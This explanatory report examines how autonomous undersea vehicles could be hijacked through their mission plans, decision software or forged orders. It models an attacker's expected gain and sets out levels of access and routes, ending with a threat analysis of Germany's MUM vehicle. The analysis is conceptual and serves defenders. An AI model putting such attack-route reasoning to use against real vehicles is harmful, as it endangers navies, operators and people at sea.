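# Hijacking autonomous undersea vehicles through their control and decision software

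## What is an autonomous undersea vehicle, and which software controls it?

An autonomous undersea vehicle (AUV) is an uncrewed craft that carries out a mission under water without continuous human steering. The wider category of uncrewed undersea vehicles (UUVs) also includes craft that a person steers from a ship, usually through a cable. Oceanographers use these vehicles to measure temperature and salinity, energy companies to inspect pipelines, and navies to look for mines and gather intelligence. They range from portable models of less than 50 kg to extra-large vehicles (XLUUVs), some of them tens of metres long, which can travel far without a support ship.

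Once an AUV has dived, its software runs it for hours or weeks without human supervision. Anyone who can change that software, or the instructions it works from, can command the vehicle. How useful this control is to an attacker depends on what the onboard programs do and which decisions people still make, and both vary widely between vehicles.

*Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain* (Furgolle, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), traces autonomous undersea vehicles to the 1950s, when the US Office of Naval Research paid for a vehicle, built by the University of Washington, to explore the Arctic. Operators steered it with sound signals, and it could work for four hours and dive to 3,000 metres. Offshore oil companies adopted remotely operated vehicles in the 1970s and 1980s for fields too deep for divers. Gliders, which need no pilot, began to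 appear in the late 1980s, but the technology only started to allow enough autonomy for complex tasks, including military ones, in the second half of the 2010s.

### What people still decide

A remotely operated vehicle has a pilot, usually on a ship, who watches camera and sonar images sent up a cable and sends steering commands back down. The Franco-British mine-countermeasures programme, MMCM, includes such vehicles, which work alongside AUVs and clearance divers to find and neutralise mines. *Uncrewed Maritime Systems*, a primer by Bajon and Grand-Clément for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), explains that the operator keeps control of navigation and responds to sensor data. Software on board may hold the vehicle level or at a fixed depth, but a person continuously decides where it goes.

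People make the decisions for a pre-programmed vehicle before launch. Underwater gliders are the clearest example. A glider has no propeller. It changes its buoyancy to sink and rise, and its wings turn part of that vertical motion into forward travel, which uses very little energy. The US Naval Oceanographic Office aims to deploy more than 50 gliders around the world, and their measurements feed the ocean models behind the US Navy's underwater forecasts. *From CONOPS to Kill Chains* (Strachan, 2026) describes a hypothetical scene in which the office's staff prepare to launch ten gliders from a ship in the eastern Atlantic. People choose the area, the depths, the measurements and the end of the mission, and the glider has little ability to depart from that plan.

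An adaptive vehicle receives a goal and plans part of the route itself. The clearest examples come from research. *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Vishwakarma, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026) cites AquaVis, a navigation system that uses live camera images to adjust a vehicle's path to the visibility in the water. The software chooses the path, but people still set the destination and the limits, and decide in advance whether it should favor a short route or a clear view when the two conflict.

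The boundary between the last two types is blurred, and a vehicle's label doesn't reliably show which type it is. Modern AUVs can avoid obstacles and change their route in response to what they measure, but Furgolle finds that they "remain largely pre-programmed", because these reactions follow parameters that engineers set beforehand. Specialists also disagree about how much autonomy a vehicle needs to be called an AUV. Bajon and Grand-Clément use "autonomy" to mean navigation and the identification of objects, and treat the use of a lethal payload separately. This distinction matters for armed vehicles, because one that navigates to an area by itself does not necessarily choose its own targets there.

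### From the command centre to the thrusters

If a company wants pictures of 20 kilometres of gas pipeline, for example, the job begins in the command centre, a station on shore or on a ship that plans missions and sends orders to the AUV. Staff there load a chart of the seabed and the known route of the pipe, and choose the speed, the height above the pipe and the sensors. The chart must be reliable because an AUV cannot see far and depends on advance knowledge of depth and currents. Navies treat such data as sensitive.

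The result is a mission plan, the stored instructions for where the vehicle should go, what it should do and when it should stop. For the pipeline, the plan might include a series of waypoints, an instruction to switch on the sonar at the first one, a minimum battery level for the journey home and a place to surface if the vehicle loses track of the pipe. Where the route is not obvious, a program called a global planner can compute it. One common method divides the chart into cells, assigns each a weight and searches for the chain of cells from start to target with the lowest total weight. The resulting plan is coarse, and Vishwakarma and colleagues note that conditions at sea often make it outdated or unworkable mid-mission.

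The vehicle therefore carries decision software, the programs that interpret sensor data and choose the next action. The software first estimates the vehicle's position. Inertial sensors record acceleration and rotation, a Doppler log uses sound to measure speed over the seabed, and the software adds up the resulting small movements. Small errors add up too, so the estimate drifts. Next, the software builds a picture of the surroundings from sonar echoes, which are sparse and sometimes ambiguous. In some vehicles, a learned model helps to classify what the echoes show. If a lost fishing net lies across the pipe, the software marks that part of its map as occupied, plans a short detour and brings the vehicle back to the pipe on the far side. Nobody at the command centre has to approve the detour, and staff there learn of it only later.

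Control software turns the chosen path into movements of thrusters, fins and ballast. For pipeline work a simple and widely used combination consists of a path made of straight lines and fixed curves, and a PID controller to keep the vehicle on it. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative. If *e* is the error, say the distance between the vehicle and the line it should follow, the controller computes a steering command *u*:

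*u* = *K*p · *e* + *K*i · ∫*e* d*t* + *K*d · d*e*/d*t*

The first term steers harder the further the vehicle has strayed. The second adds up the error over time, so a current that keeps pushing the vehicle two metres to the left eventually produces a steady correction to the right. The third responds to how quickly the error is changing, which keeps the vehicle from overshooting the pipe and weaving along it. Engineers set the three constants *K* when they tune the vehicle.

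A PID controller reacts to errors and does not look ahead, so it handles complicated manoeuvres poorly. An alternative, model predictive control, uses a mathematical model of the vehicle to simulate its next movements, picks the best series of commands, carries out the first part, then recalculates. It finds better paths but needs more computing power, which is scarce on a small battery-powered craft.

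Thrusters and fins come last. They convert the commands into force, the vehicle moves, the sensors take new readings, and the loop runs again.

In many designs, a planning program produces a path and a separate controller follows it. Other designs merge the two into a single calculation, which shortens the reaction time but makes it harder to separate deciding from steering. Furgolle observes that a single company rarely develops an entire complex AUV, and that builders connect components from different suppliers through shared standards such as the Robot Operating System, an open-source framework from 2007.

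This arrangement matters for security because each layer takes its instructions from the one above. If someone replaces the waypoints for the pipeline with waypoints along a telecommunications cable, the decision software will steer around the nets on the way and the control software will correct for the current. Both will be working correctly, so the vehicle will carry out the wrong mission unless a separate check compares the route with what the owner intended.

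### Why the vehicle has to act alone

At depth, an undersea vehicle can't stay in touch with its operator by radio or take its position from satellites, as an aerial drone can. Seawater absorbs radio energy, and higher frequencies fade faster, so the high-frequency signals used for satellite navigation don't reach a submerged vehicle. Very low frequencies, between 3 and 30 kilohertz, get through a few tens of metres of water. Extremely low frequencies go deeper, but according to Furgolle, such long-wave links need antennas several kilometres to several thousand kilometres long, which no small vehicle can carry. Light does little better, because water absorbs and scatters it.

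Sound travels well in water and is the usual means of reaching a submerged vehicle that has no cable, but it is slow. At about 1,500 metres a second, a signal takes two seconds to cover 3 km, and the reply takes another two. AUVs generally cruise at 5 to 10 knots, so in those four seconds the vehicle moves some 10 to 20 metres, farther than a camera could detect an obstacle in murky water. Changes in temperature, pressure and salinity with depth also bend the sound's path, and background noise interferes with the signal.

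The other constraint is the low data rate of acoustic modems, which send data as sound. A vehicle can classify an object on board and report its type and position in a short text message, but it cannot count on an acoustic link to carry the full stream of sonar and camera data that a pilot would want. Transmitting farther also takes more power, which comes from the same battery that drives the propeller. So an operator can tell a distant AUV to come home, but cannot realistically steer it around a fishing net. *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (García García, Grand-Clément and Holtom, 2025), another UNIDIR study, concludes that developers generally give underwater systems more autonomy unless a tether connects them to the operator.

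To use radio, an AUV must bring itself or an antenna to or near the surface. An AUV that surfaces can get a satellite position fix, which corrects the drift since the last one, and can send its results and receive new orders. Surfacing takes time and energy and gives up concealment, which may be the whole reason a naval vehicle operates under water. A communication buoy avoids some of these drawbacks by carrying the antenna to the surface while the vehicle stays submerged. The buoy can be tethered to the vehicle or released and left behind. Large vehicles can also raise a mast or tow an antenna at shallow depth. Furgolle judges none of these methods particularly suitable for small platforms.

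AUVs can also communicate through fixed networks, in which underwater microphones pick up a vehicle's acoustic messages and send them to the coast by fibre-optic line. Parts of China's "Underwater Great Wall" surveillance system seem to do this. A chain of vehicles can also relay messages towards a ship. Building such a network is difficult even close to home, so most AUVs are in contact with the command centre only in short windows. Between those windows, the vehicle follows the last plan it accepted.

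### What counts as hijacking

Hijacking means making a vehicle serve the attacker's aims by changing its software, mission plan or orders. Its sonar, battery and thrusters still work as they did before.

Hijacking a vehicle requires write access, which is the ability to change software, a model or a mission plan, not just read it. An intruder who copies the pipeline pictures from the company's server has stolen data and may have learned a lot, but the owner still controls the vehicle.

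Several other attacks interfere with a vehicle without taking it over, and news reports often conflate them. Jamming drowns out signals so that the vehicle cannot receive them. A jammed AUV continues its plan or does whatever the plan prescribes for lost contact, and the attacker cannot choose which. Spoofing, the sending of false signals that the vehicle accepts as real, is closer to hijacking. A false satellite position could pull the pipeline vehicle off its route, but this is deception rather than hijacking because the software, the plan and the orders all remain the owner's. The attacker's influence lasts only as long as the vehicle trusts the signal or carries the error forward. Spoofing becomes a means of hijacking when the false signal is a forged order that the vehicle obeys.

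Stealing an undersea vehicle means physically taking it. In 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American one in the South China Sea, close to the US ship operating it, and returned it a few days later. This was not a hijacking, because the vehicle did nothing on China's behalf, but Furgolle thinks the seizure probably helped China's own development programme. Vehicles can also be captured by accident. Indonesian fishermen caught an unmarked glider, probably a Chinese military one, in their nets, in what Furgolle says was 2021.

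Sabotage disables or destroys the vehicle, for example by making it sink, whereas a hijacker who changes the waypoints redirects a vehicle that still works. Sabotage can also be done through software, in which case it may need the same write access as a hijacking.

Bajon and Grand-Clément list jamming, spoofing and hacking as threats to the data links between remotely piloted vehicles and their operators, and they consider surface craft especially exposed. That makes sense because surface craft are always within reach of radio. An AUV has no link for most of its mission, so changes to its onboard software or plan would last longer than interference with the link.

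### What is in service and on trial in late 2026

Counts of these vehicles depend on what one includes. García García and colleagues identified 60 military development programmes for surface and underwater craft in 17 countries between 2019 and 2024, and found that most of the recent ones were for underwater craft. Their list is based on open sources, and they do not claim it is complete. For 53 per cent of the underwater systems, they could not establish whether the vehicle carries, or could carry, weapons. Furgolle covers only underwater projects and lists the main recent military ones, such as Germany's extra-large MUM, in 18 countries, including the United States, China, Indonesia and both Koreas.

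Militaries still use undersea vehicles mainly for surveillance and mine countermeasures. In January 2026, Furgolle described many of the extra-large vehicles unveiled so far as demonstrators or craft in early testing, whose capabilities had not yet been proven in operations. García García and colleagues verified 43 attacks by uncrewed craft at sea from 2019 to 2024, including one in 2019 and at least 22 in 2024. Surface craft carried out nearly all of them.

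Ukraine says it broke that pattern on 15 December 2025. Its security service, the SBU, announced that "Sub Sea Baby" underwater drones had hit and disabled a Russian missile-carrying submarine at its berth in Novorossiysk, on the Black Sea. Reuters (2025) confirmed the location of the SBU's video, which shows a powerful explosion at a pier, and reported that the Russian fleet denied harm to any ship, submarine or crew. Some damage still looks likely, because Plunkett and Barton (2025), in *Ukraine claims successful UUV strike on Russian Kilo-class submarine*, observed for the defence publisher Janes that two of the three submarines in that part of the base had moved after the explosion, while the one nearest the blast had not and appeared to sit low at the stern. The strike is weak evidence about what autonomous decision software can do in combat, however, because TWZ's *Ukraine Claims World's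 First Underwater Drone Attack On Russian Submarine* called much about the vehicle a mystery and left open whether an underwater drone had carried out the attack.

The largest operational use of these vehicles in 2026 was in the Strait of Hormuz, where the US Navy sent divers and underwater drones to clear Iranian mines during the war with Iran (Stephen N R, 2026, *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz*). By 29 August, four months after the United States said the work was starting, US Central Command had declared the mines cleared (Slayton, 2026, *Navy has cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz, CENTCOM says*). By June, Britain had put a new underwater mine-disposal system aboard the support ship RFA Lyme Bay for a planned multinational clearance operation (Schuler, 2026, *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape*).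 The Jerusalem Post's *US Navy orders more underwater drones as Iran attacks on Hormuz intensify* reports larger US orders of Lionfish, a vehicle for mine detection and reconnaissance.

Extra-large vehicles are moving from demonstration towards purchase. Australia has committed A$1.7 billion to Ghost Shark, a vehicle from the American company Anduril, and Shephard's *Could the Royal Navy's Type 93 programme follow the Ghost Shark playbook?* treats that programme as a possible model for Britain. In March 2026 the US Navy chose Anduril to develop its own extra-large vehicle. The choice followed a demonstration that *US Navy partners with Anduril to develop XL underwater vessel* (Fletcher, 2026) describes as the longest yet by a craft of this class.

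Britain's experimental 19-tonne Excalibur launched an American Mk 48 heavyweight torpedo at a test range in Scotland on 13 September 2026. Barrett (2026), in *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible*, describes the launch as a proof of concept, so it does not mean that an armed Excalibur is in service. The US Navy says the test validated the mechanical, electrical and software connections between the torpedo and the vehicle.

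## Why does greater autonomy raise the payoff from taking control?

Owners give an undersea vehicle more autonomy so that it can work where nobody can steer it. Two UNIDIR papers argue that this also makes its software a better target. One of them, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015), predicts a cycle of measures and countermeasures in which opponents look for ways of "hijacking" autonomous systems or interfering with them. The more autonomous a system is, the more it relies on its software, which in UNIDIR's view "will be a critical point of vulnerability". An owner who cannot communicate with a vehicle under water also has no obvious way of knowing whether someone has tampered with it.

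Two years later, Vignard developed the argument in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, written for UNIDIR. All weapons of one class may share a software flaw, and it may go unnoticed for longer because the people responsible are further away in space and time. An attacker who exploited the flaw could even turn a weapon against the force that deployed it. Vignard concludes that dealing with cyber faults "simply has higher stakes with autonomous systems". ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on military AI, similarly argues that attacks can turn an opponent's reliance on autonomy "from an advantage into a targetable vulnerability".

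The two UNIDIR papers together suggest five reasons, not equally strong, why autonomy raises the payoff from taking control: more of the vehicle's decisions rest on software, a change to that software keeps working without a link to the attacker, people take longer to notice, every vehicle with the same code shares its flaws, and owners give autonomous vehicles more valuable tasks. Both papers are about weapons and put many of their points as questions, and neither describes an actual hijacking of an undersea vehicle.

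### A simple model of the attacker's gain

An attacker deciding whether to attempt a hijacking could estimate the expected gain, meaning the average result over many such attempts:

expected gain = *p* × *n* × *v* × *t* − *c*

Here *p* is the chance of getting a working change into the software, mission plan or orders, and *n* is the number of vehicles that change affects. Controlling one vehicle for an hour is worth *v* to the attacker, and *t* is the number of hours until the mission finishes or someone intervenes, ending that control. The attacker incurs the cost, *c*, whether or not the attempt works.

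The numbers in this example are invented. They set *v* at 1 and leave out *c*.

| Target | *p* | *n* | *t* (hours) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated vehicle | 0.10 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Autonomous vehicle | 0.02 | 1 | 24 | 0.48 |
| Five autonomous vehicles sharing software | 0.02 | 5 | 24 | 2.4 |
| Autonomous vehicle, control cut to one hour | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |

The pilot of the remotely operated vehicle notices the problem and stops the vehicle after 12 minutes. An attempt to hijack the autonomous vehicle is one-fifth as likely to succeed, but the attacker keeps control 120 times as long, so the expected gain is 24 times as large. The autonomous vehicle would become the worse target only if *p*, the chance of hijacking it, fell below about 0.0008 (1 in 1,200). Limiting the attacker's control to one hour would also make the expected gains equal.

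Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Center for a New American Security, 2016) offers a close parallel. It defines a system's "damage potential" as the damage it could do, if it failed, before a person could correct it. This depends on how hazardous the task is and how long the correction takes, and Scharre tells militaries to consider the total for all systems of the same type in operation. This total is roughly *n* × *v* × *t* from the owner's side.

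Scharre illustrates the effect of time with two weapons that attack radars. HARM, a missile that someone fires at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes. Harpy, a drone that searches a wide area and dives into the radar it finds, can fly for more than two and a half hours. If the same fault made both mistake friendly equipment for enemy radars, Harpy would be more likely to find a wrong target, even if the two warheads were the same size. CNAS counts hacking among several causes of failure. Hacking may well be the worst of them for the owner, because an attacker can choose the effect, which would be arbitrary in a malfunction.

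There seem to be no published measurements of *p* or *c* for undersea vehicles, so the model can help to compare situations but not to estimate how much any real hijacking would be worth.

### More decisions rest on software

The pilot of a remotely operated vehicle can overrule software that behaves oddly. Nobody can do that for an AUV during a dive, so UNIDIR is right that its owner depends more on the code. But "autonomy" can mean either a lack of supervision or sophisticated decision-making, and Scharre points out that a system can have one without the other. A glider makes very few decisions, yet it can travel for weeks with little supervision. An attacker who changed its plan might control it for as long as they could control a far more advanced vehicle, but that control would be worth less because a glider is slow and carries little besides sensors.

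In the model, lack of supervision mainly raises *t*. Sophistication mainly raises *v*, because a vehicle that can do harder jobs for its owner can also do them for an attacker. Furgolle found that AUVs remain largely pre-programmed, which suggests that for many of today's vehicles, the mission plan is as useful a target as the decision software.

Sophistication may also raise *p*, because larger programs contain more mistakes. CNAS cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even at the lower rate, a million lines would contain 100 to 500 errors. Many would be useless to an attacker, but *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) notes that an attacker needs only one that works. It adds that autonomy software runs on top of many layers of operating systems and libraries with known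 vulnerabilities of their own.

It is harder to show that autonomous weapons are easier to break into than other weapons. Vignard cites a 2014 review by the Pentagon's testing office, which found significant vulnerabilities in nearly all the American weapon systems it had tested. So *p* is unlikely to be zero for any complex military vehicle, but the review gives little evidence about whether autonomy increases *p*.

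### A change persists without a link

An intruder steering a remotely operated vehicle must stay connected throughout the takeover, so the owner can end it by cutting the connection. In an autonomous vehicle, a changed program or mission plan is already on board and needs no further contact. Vignard makes the related point that an attacker can leave flaws unknown to a system's developers "lying in wait" and trigger them without warning.

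This is probably the strongest part of the argument for undersea vehicles, because a submerged AUV follows its stored plan whoever wrote it.

However, the water blocks the attacker's communication with the vehicle as well as the owner's. If a ship that the attacker wanted to follow has left the area, the attacker cannot send the vehicle after it, and if the decision software chooses an unexpected detour, the attacker cannot correct the course. An hour of control through a stored change is therefore usually worth less than an hour of live steering. Halving *v* for the autonomous vehicle in the example reduces its expected gain to 0.24, still 12 times the figure for the remotely operated one.

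How long control lasts also depends on what the attacker changed. A false mission plan stops mattering when the mission ends, but altered software may stay on the vehicle for later missions until the owner reinstalls a clean copy. Vignard mentions the Heartbleed bug, which was present in many of the world's computer systems for nearly two and a half years before anyone discovered it, and an estimate that such flaws remain open for ten months on average. These figures measure how long a break-in is possible, which is usually longer than an intruder stays in control, so they are no guide to *t*. They do suggest that an owner could launch a vehicle many times without knowing about a flaw in it.

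### People notice later

How quickly a person can correct a failing system depends on how it is supervised. Scharre distinguishes three types of supervision: the system waits for approval after each task, acts while a person watches and can step in, or acts where nobody can intervene in time. An AUV out of contact falls into the third category, so its owner may learn of a problem only when the vehicle surfaces in the wrong place or fails to surface.

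Vignard adds that learned software could make attacks harder to detect even when people are watching. Operators who grow used to a system finding surprising solutions can no longer rely on surprising behaviour as a sign of an attack.

The example's contrast between 12 minutes and 24 hours may be too sharp, because human supervisors can also be slow to find faults. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which CNAS describes, operators sat in a control room with some 2,000 alarms. Although nobody was trying to deceive them, they took eight minutes to find that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to find that another valve was stuck open.

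*US Coast Guard and FBI board oil tanker to investigate cyber attack* (Cluley, 2026) reports that hackers allegedly interfered with the engine speed and fuel systems of the fully crewed supertanker VL Prosperity in August 2026 and cut its communications for 30 hours. Specialists boarded two weeks later and spent four days investigating and helping the crew clear the ship's systems, so having people on board did not end the matter quickly. *Understanding Cybersecurity on a Ship* (gHale, 2026) reports one possible reason. Georgia Tech researchers interviewed 20 military sailors and found a gap between the emergencies sailors train for and the ways a cyberattack can compromise the systems they depend on. The sample is small, but the finding fits ARI's broader claim that human supervision of autonomous weapons "collapses under realistic operational conditions".

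If a distracted pilot took 4.8 hours to notice a hijacking, the remotely operated vehicle in the example would offer the attacker an expected gain of 0.48, the same as the autonomous one. The duration of control, *t*, depends on how soon someone recognises the problem and can act on it, so an owner can shorten it for an AUV without steering the vehicle. If the AUV has to surface every six hours and staff compare its position with the plan, control should last about six hours at most and the expected gain falls to 0.12. This works only if the position report comes from equipment that the attacker has not altered.

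### Vehicles share their flaws

People make mistakes in different ways, so Scharre considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of them across a battlefield would all make the same error at once, whereas identical programs can. When eight American F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, every onboard computer system shut down because testing had missed how the software would react to the line. No attacker was involved, but one mistake affected the whole formation at once.

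For undersea vehicles, *n* could be large, judging by the US Navy's planned glider fleet. A flaw in a shared framework such as the Robot Operating System might also affect vehicles with different owners.

The example understates what sharing does. Suppose that the five vehicles ran five different programs and that the attacker had a separate 0.02 chance against each. The expected gain before costs would still be 2.4. What changes is the spread of outcomes:

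- With shared software, the attacker has a 2 per cent chance of controlling all five vehicles and a 98 per cent chance of controlling none.
- With five different programs, the attacker has a chance of nearly 10 per cent of controlling at least one vehicle, but the chance of controlling all five is about one in 300 million.

Shared software can make an attack worthwhile when no single vehicle would justify the expense. If developing a working attack costs 0.5, an attempt on one autonomous vehicle loses 0.02 on average, and five separate attempts lose 0.1. One attempt on a flaw shared by all five vehicles gains 1.9 on average.

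This holds only if the attacker can deliver the change to every vehicle. Knowing about a flaw in 50 gliders doesn't give an attacker write access to them, particularly if most are under water. *Architecture-Based Security for UxVs* (Berzins, 2020), a paper from the US Naval Postgraduate School, proposes that different types of uncrewed vehicle share security components, so that one improvement can serve all of them and reach the fleet sooner. Each vehicle would have its own encryption key, changed for every mission, to contain the damage if an enemy captures a vehicle. Sharing then raises *n* but may reduce *p*, since the shared parts get more testing. Vignard leaves the same trade-off unsettled, noting that varied software limits failures across a fleet but makes it harder for systems to work together.

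### Vehicles get more valuable tasks

Most attackers would gain little from controlling a vehicle that measures salinity. An armed vehicle would be worth more to them, and navies are moving toward arming theirs. Shephard's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements* takes Excalibur's September launch as a sign that allied navies are looking beyond surveillance and considering strike roles for large undersea vehicles. *US and UK achieve historic first with drone submarine torpedo launch* (Szondy, 2026) notes that the weapon was an exercise torpedo, so the launch is better evidence of what navies want than of what a hijacker could obtain today.

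A hijacker may be able to control an armed vehicle's movements without controlling its weapon. Berzins describes a reluctance to let uncrewed systems use weapons autonomously, because a wrong decision could have severe consequences and nobody has settled who would be legally responsible. If firing requires a separate order from a person, a hijacker who has changed only the route gains a large, expensive vehicle but cannot launch its torpedo. The payoff rises with the number of functions the attacker can reach, which may be far fewer than the vehicle has.

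Factors other than autonomy can also raise *v*. Arming a remotely operated craft with a torpedo, for example, would make it more valuable to a hijacker. Autonomy contributes when it makes a task possible, such as a long patrol far from any support ship.

### Where the model fails

In the model, the value of control builds up hour by hour. This assumption is reasonable for spying or mapping the seabed, but it fails when a single act does all the harm. According to UNIDIR's 2015 paper, an accidental attack or collision involving another country's military could, in a period of tension, trigger retaliation and a wider conflict. A hijacker might try to cause such a collision on purpose, after which further hours of control would add little.

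The payoff from a single harmful act depends mainly on whether the vehicle can reach its target before anyone stops it. Suppose that a collision with a warship is worth 10 to the attacker whenever it happens. If the ship is five minutes away, the pilot of a remotely operated vehicle notices too late, and the expected gain is 0.10 × 10 = 1. The expected gain from the autonomous vehicle is only 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, so it is the poorer target. If the ship is two hours away, the pilot has time to intervene, and the gain from the remotely operated vehicle drops to zero while the gain from the autonomous one stays at 0.2. Limiting the attacker's control to one hour would prevent the distant collision but not the near one.

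Another weakness is that *v* and *t* depend on each other. The further a hijacked vehicle strays from its plan, the sooner its owner is likely to notice, so an attacker may have to choose between a few hours of valuable use and several days of much less valuable use. Multiplying the highest plausible value by the longest plausible time therefore overstates the gain.

The attacker's gain can also differ greatly from the owner's loss. Vignard imagines an autonomous weapon striking civilians or friendly forces after an attack on its software. The owner might have to ground the whole class while investigators determined whether a malfunction, a human error or an enemy was responsible. The owner would then lose the use of vehicles the attacker had never touched, long after the attacker's control had ended. A short hijacking of one vehicle might therefore be enough for an enemy who mainly wants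 a fleet out of action.

### Fewer links mean fewer chances of takeover

UNIDIR's 2015 paper itself raises the main objection, which is that limiting communications helps a vehicle stay hidden and "reduces opportunities for jamming, disruption or take-over of the system". An attacker cannot send a false order to a vehicle that isn't receiving messages. Topcu and colleagues similarly identify network access as a key enabler of cyberattacks on autonomous systems. Vignard notes that some people respond to the threat of jamming by calling for more autonomous weapons, so that an arsenal can keep working without its communication links.

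UNIDIR describes a paradox in which the silence that protects a vehicle also prevents its owner from updating the mission, checking the vehicle's condition or tracking its position. In the model, less communication lowers *p* and raises *t*.

Suppose that, of the invented 0.10 chance of hijacking the remotely operated vehicle, 0.08 depends on a live link and 0.02 on access before launch. Removing the link eliminates the 0.08 and leaves the 0.02 unchanged, but a change made before launch now lasts for 24 hours instead of 12 minutes. Greater autonomy therefore lowers the chance of success, as the objection holds, while raising the value of success, as UNIDIR argues.

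For an owner, the difference is between frequent small losses and rare large ones. At these odds, ten attempts on remotely operated vehicles produce one hijacking on average, and it takes 50 attempts on autonomous vehicles to produce one. Whether the total risk falls depends on how much worse each hijacking is, and on how many more attempts the larger prize attracts. Autonomy should lower the total risk in the following circumstances:

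- **The remaining routes are well protected.** If the owner guards software and mission plans so carefully before launch that *p* falls faster than *n* × *v* × *t* rises, the vehicle is a worse target than before.
- **Something limits the attacker's time.** Short missions help, as do runtime monitors, such as the backup controller in *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025), which disconnects a ship's main controller when it deviates from set limits. In the example, autonomy reduces the expected gain once control lasts less than an hour.
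- **The harm would come from one quick act.** A pilot has no time to prevent it, so the lower chance of takeover is what counts.
- **The attempt costs more than it is worth.** An attacker who expects to lose money or expose a valuable method may never try.

The objection is weakest for long deployments. Vignard points out that long deployments give an adversary more time to find and exploit a flaw, and asks whether the owner of a distant vehicle could then patch it, recall it or at least make it shut down safely. An attacker who finds a flaw while the vehicle is away can use it only if there is still some way to reach the vehicle. But if someone altered the software before launch, the vehicle's silence also makes it harder for the owner to find or undo the change.

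### Destroying, jamming or stealing the vehicle instead

Even a positive expected gain does not make hijacking the best choice, because an attacker can often get what they want in simpler ways.

An enemy who only wants the vehicle gone can try to destroy it without understanding its software. The political risk may be low, since Berzins expects retaliation to be less likely when a platform has no crew. But the enemy must first find the vehicle. In a conference talk, *Surviving the underwater battlespace, without a crew*, Martin (2025), a consultant at the defence company QinetiQ, warned that detecting and intercepting undersea vehicles may be challenging and that their ability to survive an attack is poorly understood. Hijacking avoids the search at sea if the attacker can reach the software ashore.

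Jamming is easier than rewriting a vehicle's software, and it may be enough against a craft that needs constant radio orders. It does much less to an AUV, which is designed to operate out of contact. By protecting a vehicle from jamming, autonomy gives a determined opponent more reason to attack the software.

Stealing a vehicle gives the attacker its hardware and stored data. Berzins considers uncrewed craft more susceptible to capture than crewed ones, and says it is extremely difficult to protect a system from someone with physical access to it. The Chinese navy's seizure of an American vehicle in 2016 involved no known software attack. Theft could also help an attacker hijack other vehicles of the same type, because the attacker can study the captured vehicle's code. Separate keys for each vehicle would make that harder.

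An attacker may find it cheaper to use its own vehicle than to hijack someone else's. *The New Enemy Below*, an article from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American think tank, notes that an enemy who wants to attack a fibre-optic cable or an oil terminal can launch a few small undersea vehicles from a civilian boat or a nearby pier. Such an attacker avoids the uncertainty in *p* and knows what the vehicle will do.

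Hijacking is therefore worthwhile only when its expected gain exceeds that of the best alternative. If destroying the autonomous vehicle in the example would bring a net gain of 0.3, hijacking it is worthwhile only when *c* is below 0.18. The extra effort makes most sense when the attacker needs the vehicle to keep working, wants to affect many vehicles at once, or needs something that only the owner's vehicle can provide, such as its payload, its position near a well-guarded target or its ability to pass as the owner's.

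A pipeline company's survey vehicle rarely offers any of these things to someone who wants to damage the pipe, and buying a similar vehicle would usually be easier. An extra-large vehicle armed with a heavyweight torpedo might offer them, because few attackers could buy one. But they would need to control the weapon as well as the route before the navy noticed.

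## What access would an attacker need, and which routes matter most?

In the model of the attacker's gain, access determines *p*, the chance of success. The part of the system an attacker reaches also determines what they can make the vehicle do.

### Four levels of access

The lowest level of access is reading data. Someone who copies the pipeline survey vehicle's plan, sonar records or software learns where it will be and how it works. This can help prepare a more serious attack, because the plan shows where a boat could wait for the vehicle, and a copy of the software lets the attacker look for flaws.

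The next level is influence over sensor inputs. An attacker might broadcast false satellite positions, or false messages on AIS, the radio system ships use to announce their identity and position. The decision software then responds correctly to false information. The attacker cannot give the software a new task and has to guess how it will react.

At the third level, the attacker can issue orders that the vehicle accepts as coming from the command centre, either by forging them or by sending them from the real centre. The attacker can order anything the owner could, such as a new waypoint or an early return to the surface, but nothing more. If the software blocks orders to leave a permitted area, it will block the attacker's too. Orders also need a working link, which the owner may be able to use to cancel them.

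Write access is the highest level, and its effect depends on what the attacker can change. An attacker who can change the mission plan can set the route and tasks for one mission, within the limits the software enforces. Changing the software itself can remove those limits and make the vehicle send its owner a false position.

An attacker has hijacked a vehicle only if it accepts their orders or they have write access to its software, because only then does it follow their instructions. This boundary is debatable. Bhatti and Humphreys, in a 2017 article on steering ships with false GPS signals, called the result "hostile control", and an attacker who could keep that up for hours would get much of what a hijacker wants. The distinction is still useful because the attacks need different defenses. Checking that orders are genuine can catch a forged order, and comparing several sensors can catch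 a false satellite signal, but neither defense works against the other attack.

An attacker may use one level of access to gain the next. For example, a stolen file may contain a password, and an accepted order may carry a whole new mission plan. Ritz, Loewe and colleagues (2024) instead group attacks by their result into leaked data, disrupted operation and hijacking in *By-Design Risk Mitigation for Large Uncrewed Underwater Vehicles (UUVs)*. A single break-in could lead to any of the three, depending on how far the intruder gets.

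### The threat analysis of the MUM vehicle

The most detailed public study of these routes seems to be *Threat Analysis for Novel Underwater Vehicles*, which examines the Modifiable Underwater Mothership (MUM), a German extra-large vehicle. Nies, Wolsing and Bauer, who were responsible for cyber security within the MUM project, presented it at a workshop in Bremerhaven in June 2024. To their knowledge, it was the first published threat analysis of an extra-large underwater vehicle. It was a desk study and did not test any attacks.

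The system studied consists of the vehicle, called MUM, with its accessories, a command centre, and the communication between them. MUM is built for offshore work such as inspection and repair, and may carry a small remotely operated vehicle for close work. It uses Wi-Fi at short range, mobile phone networks at medium range and satellites at long range, and can send up a buoy to stay in contact while submerged. After leaving busy waters, it is meant to travel to the work site by itself, where experts at the command centre may then do the work by remote control.

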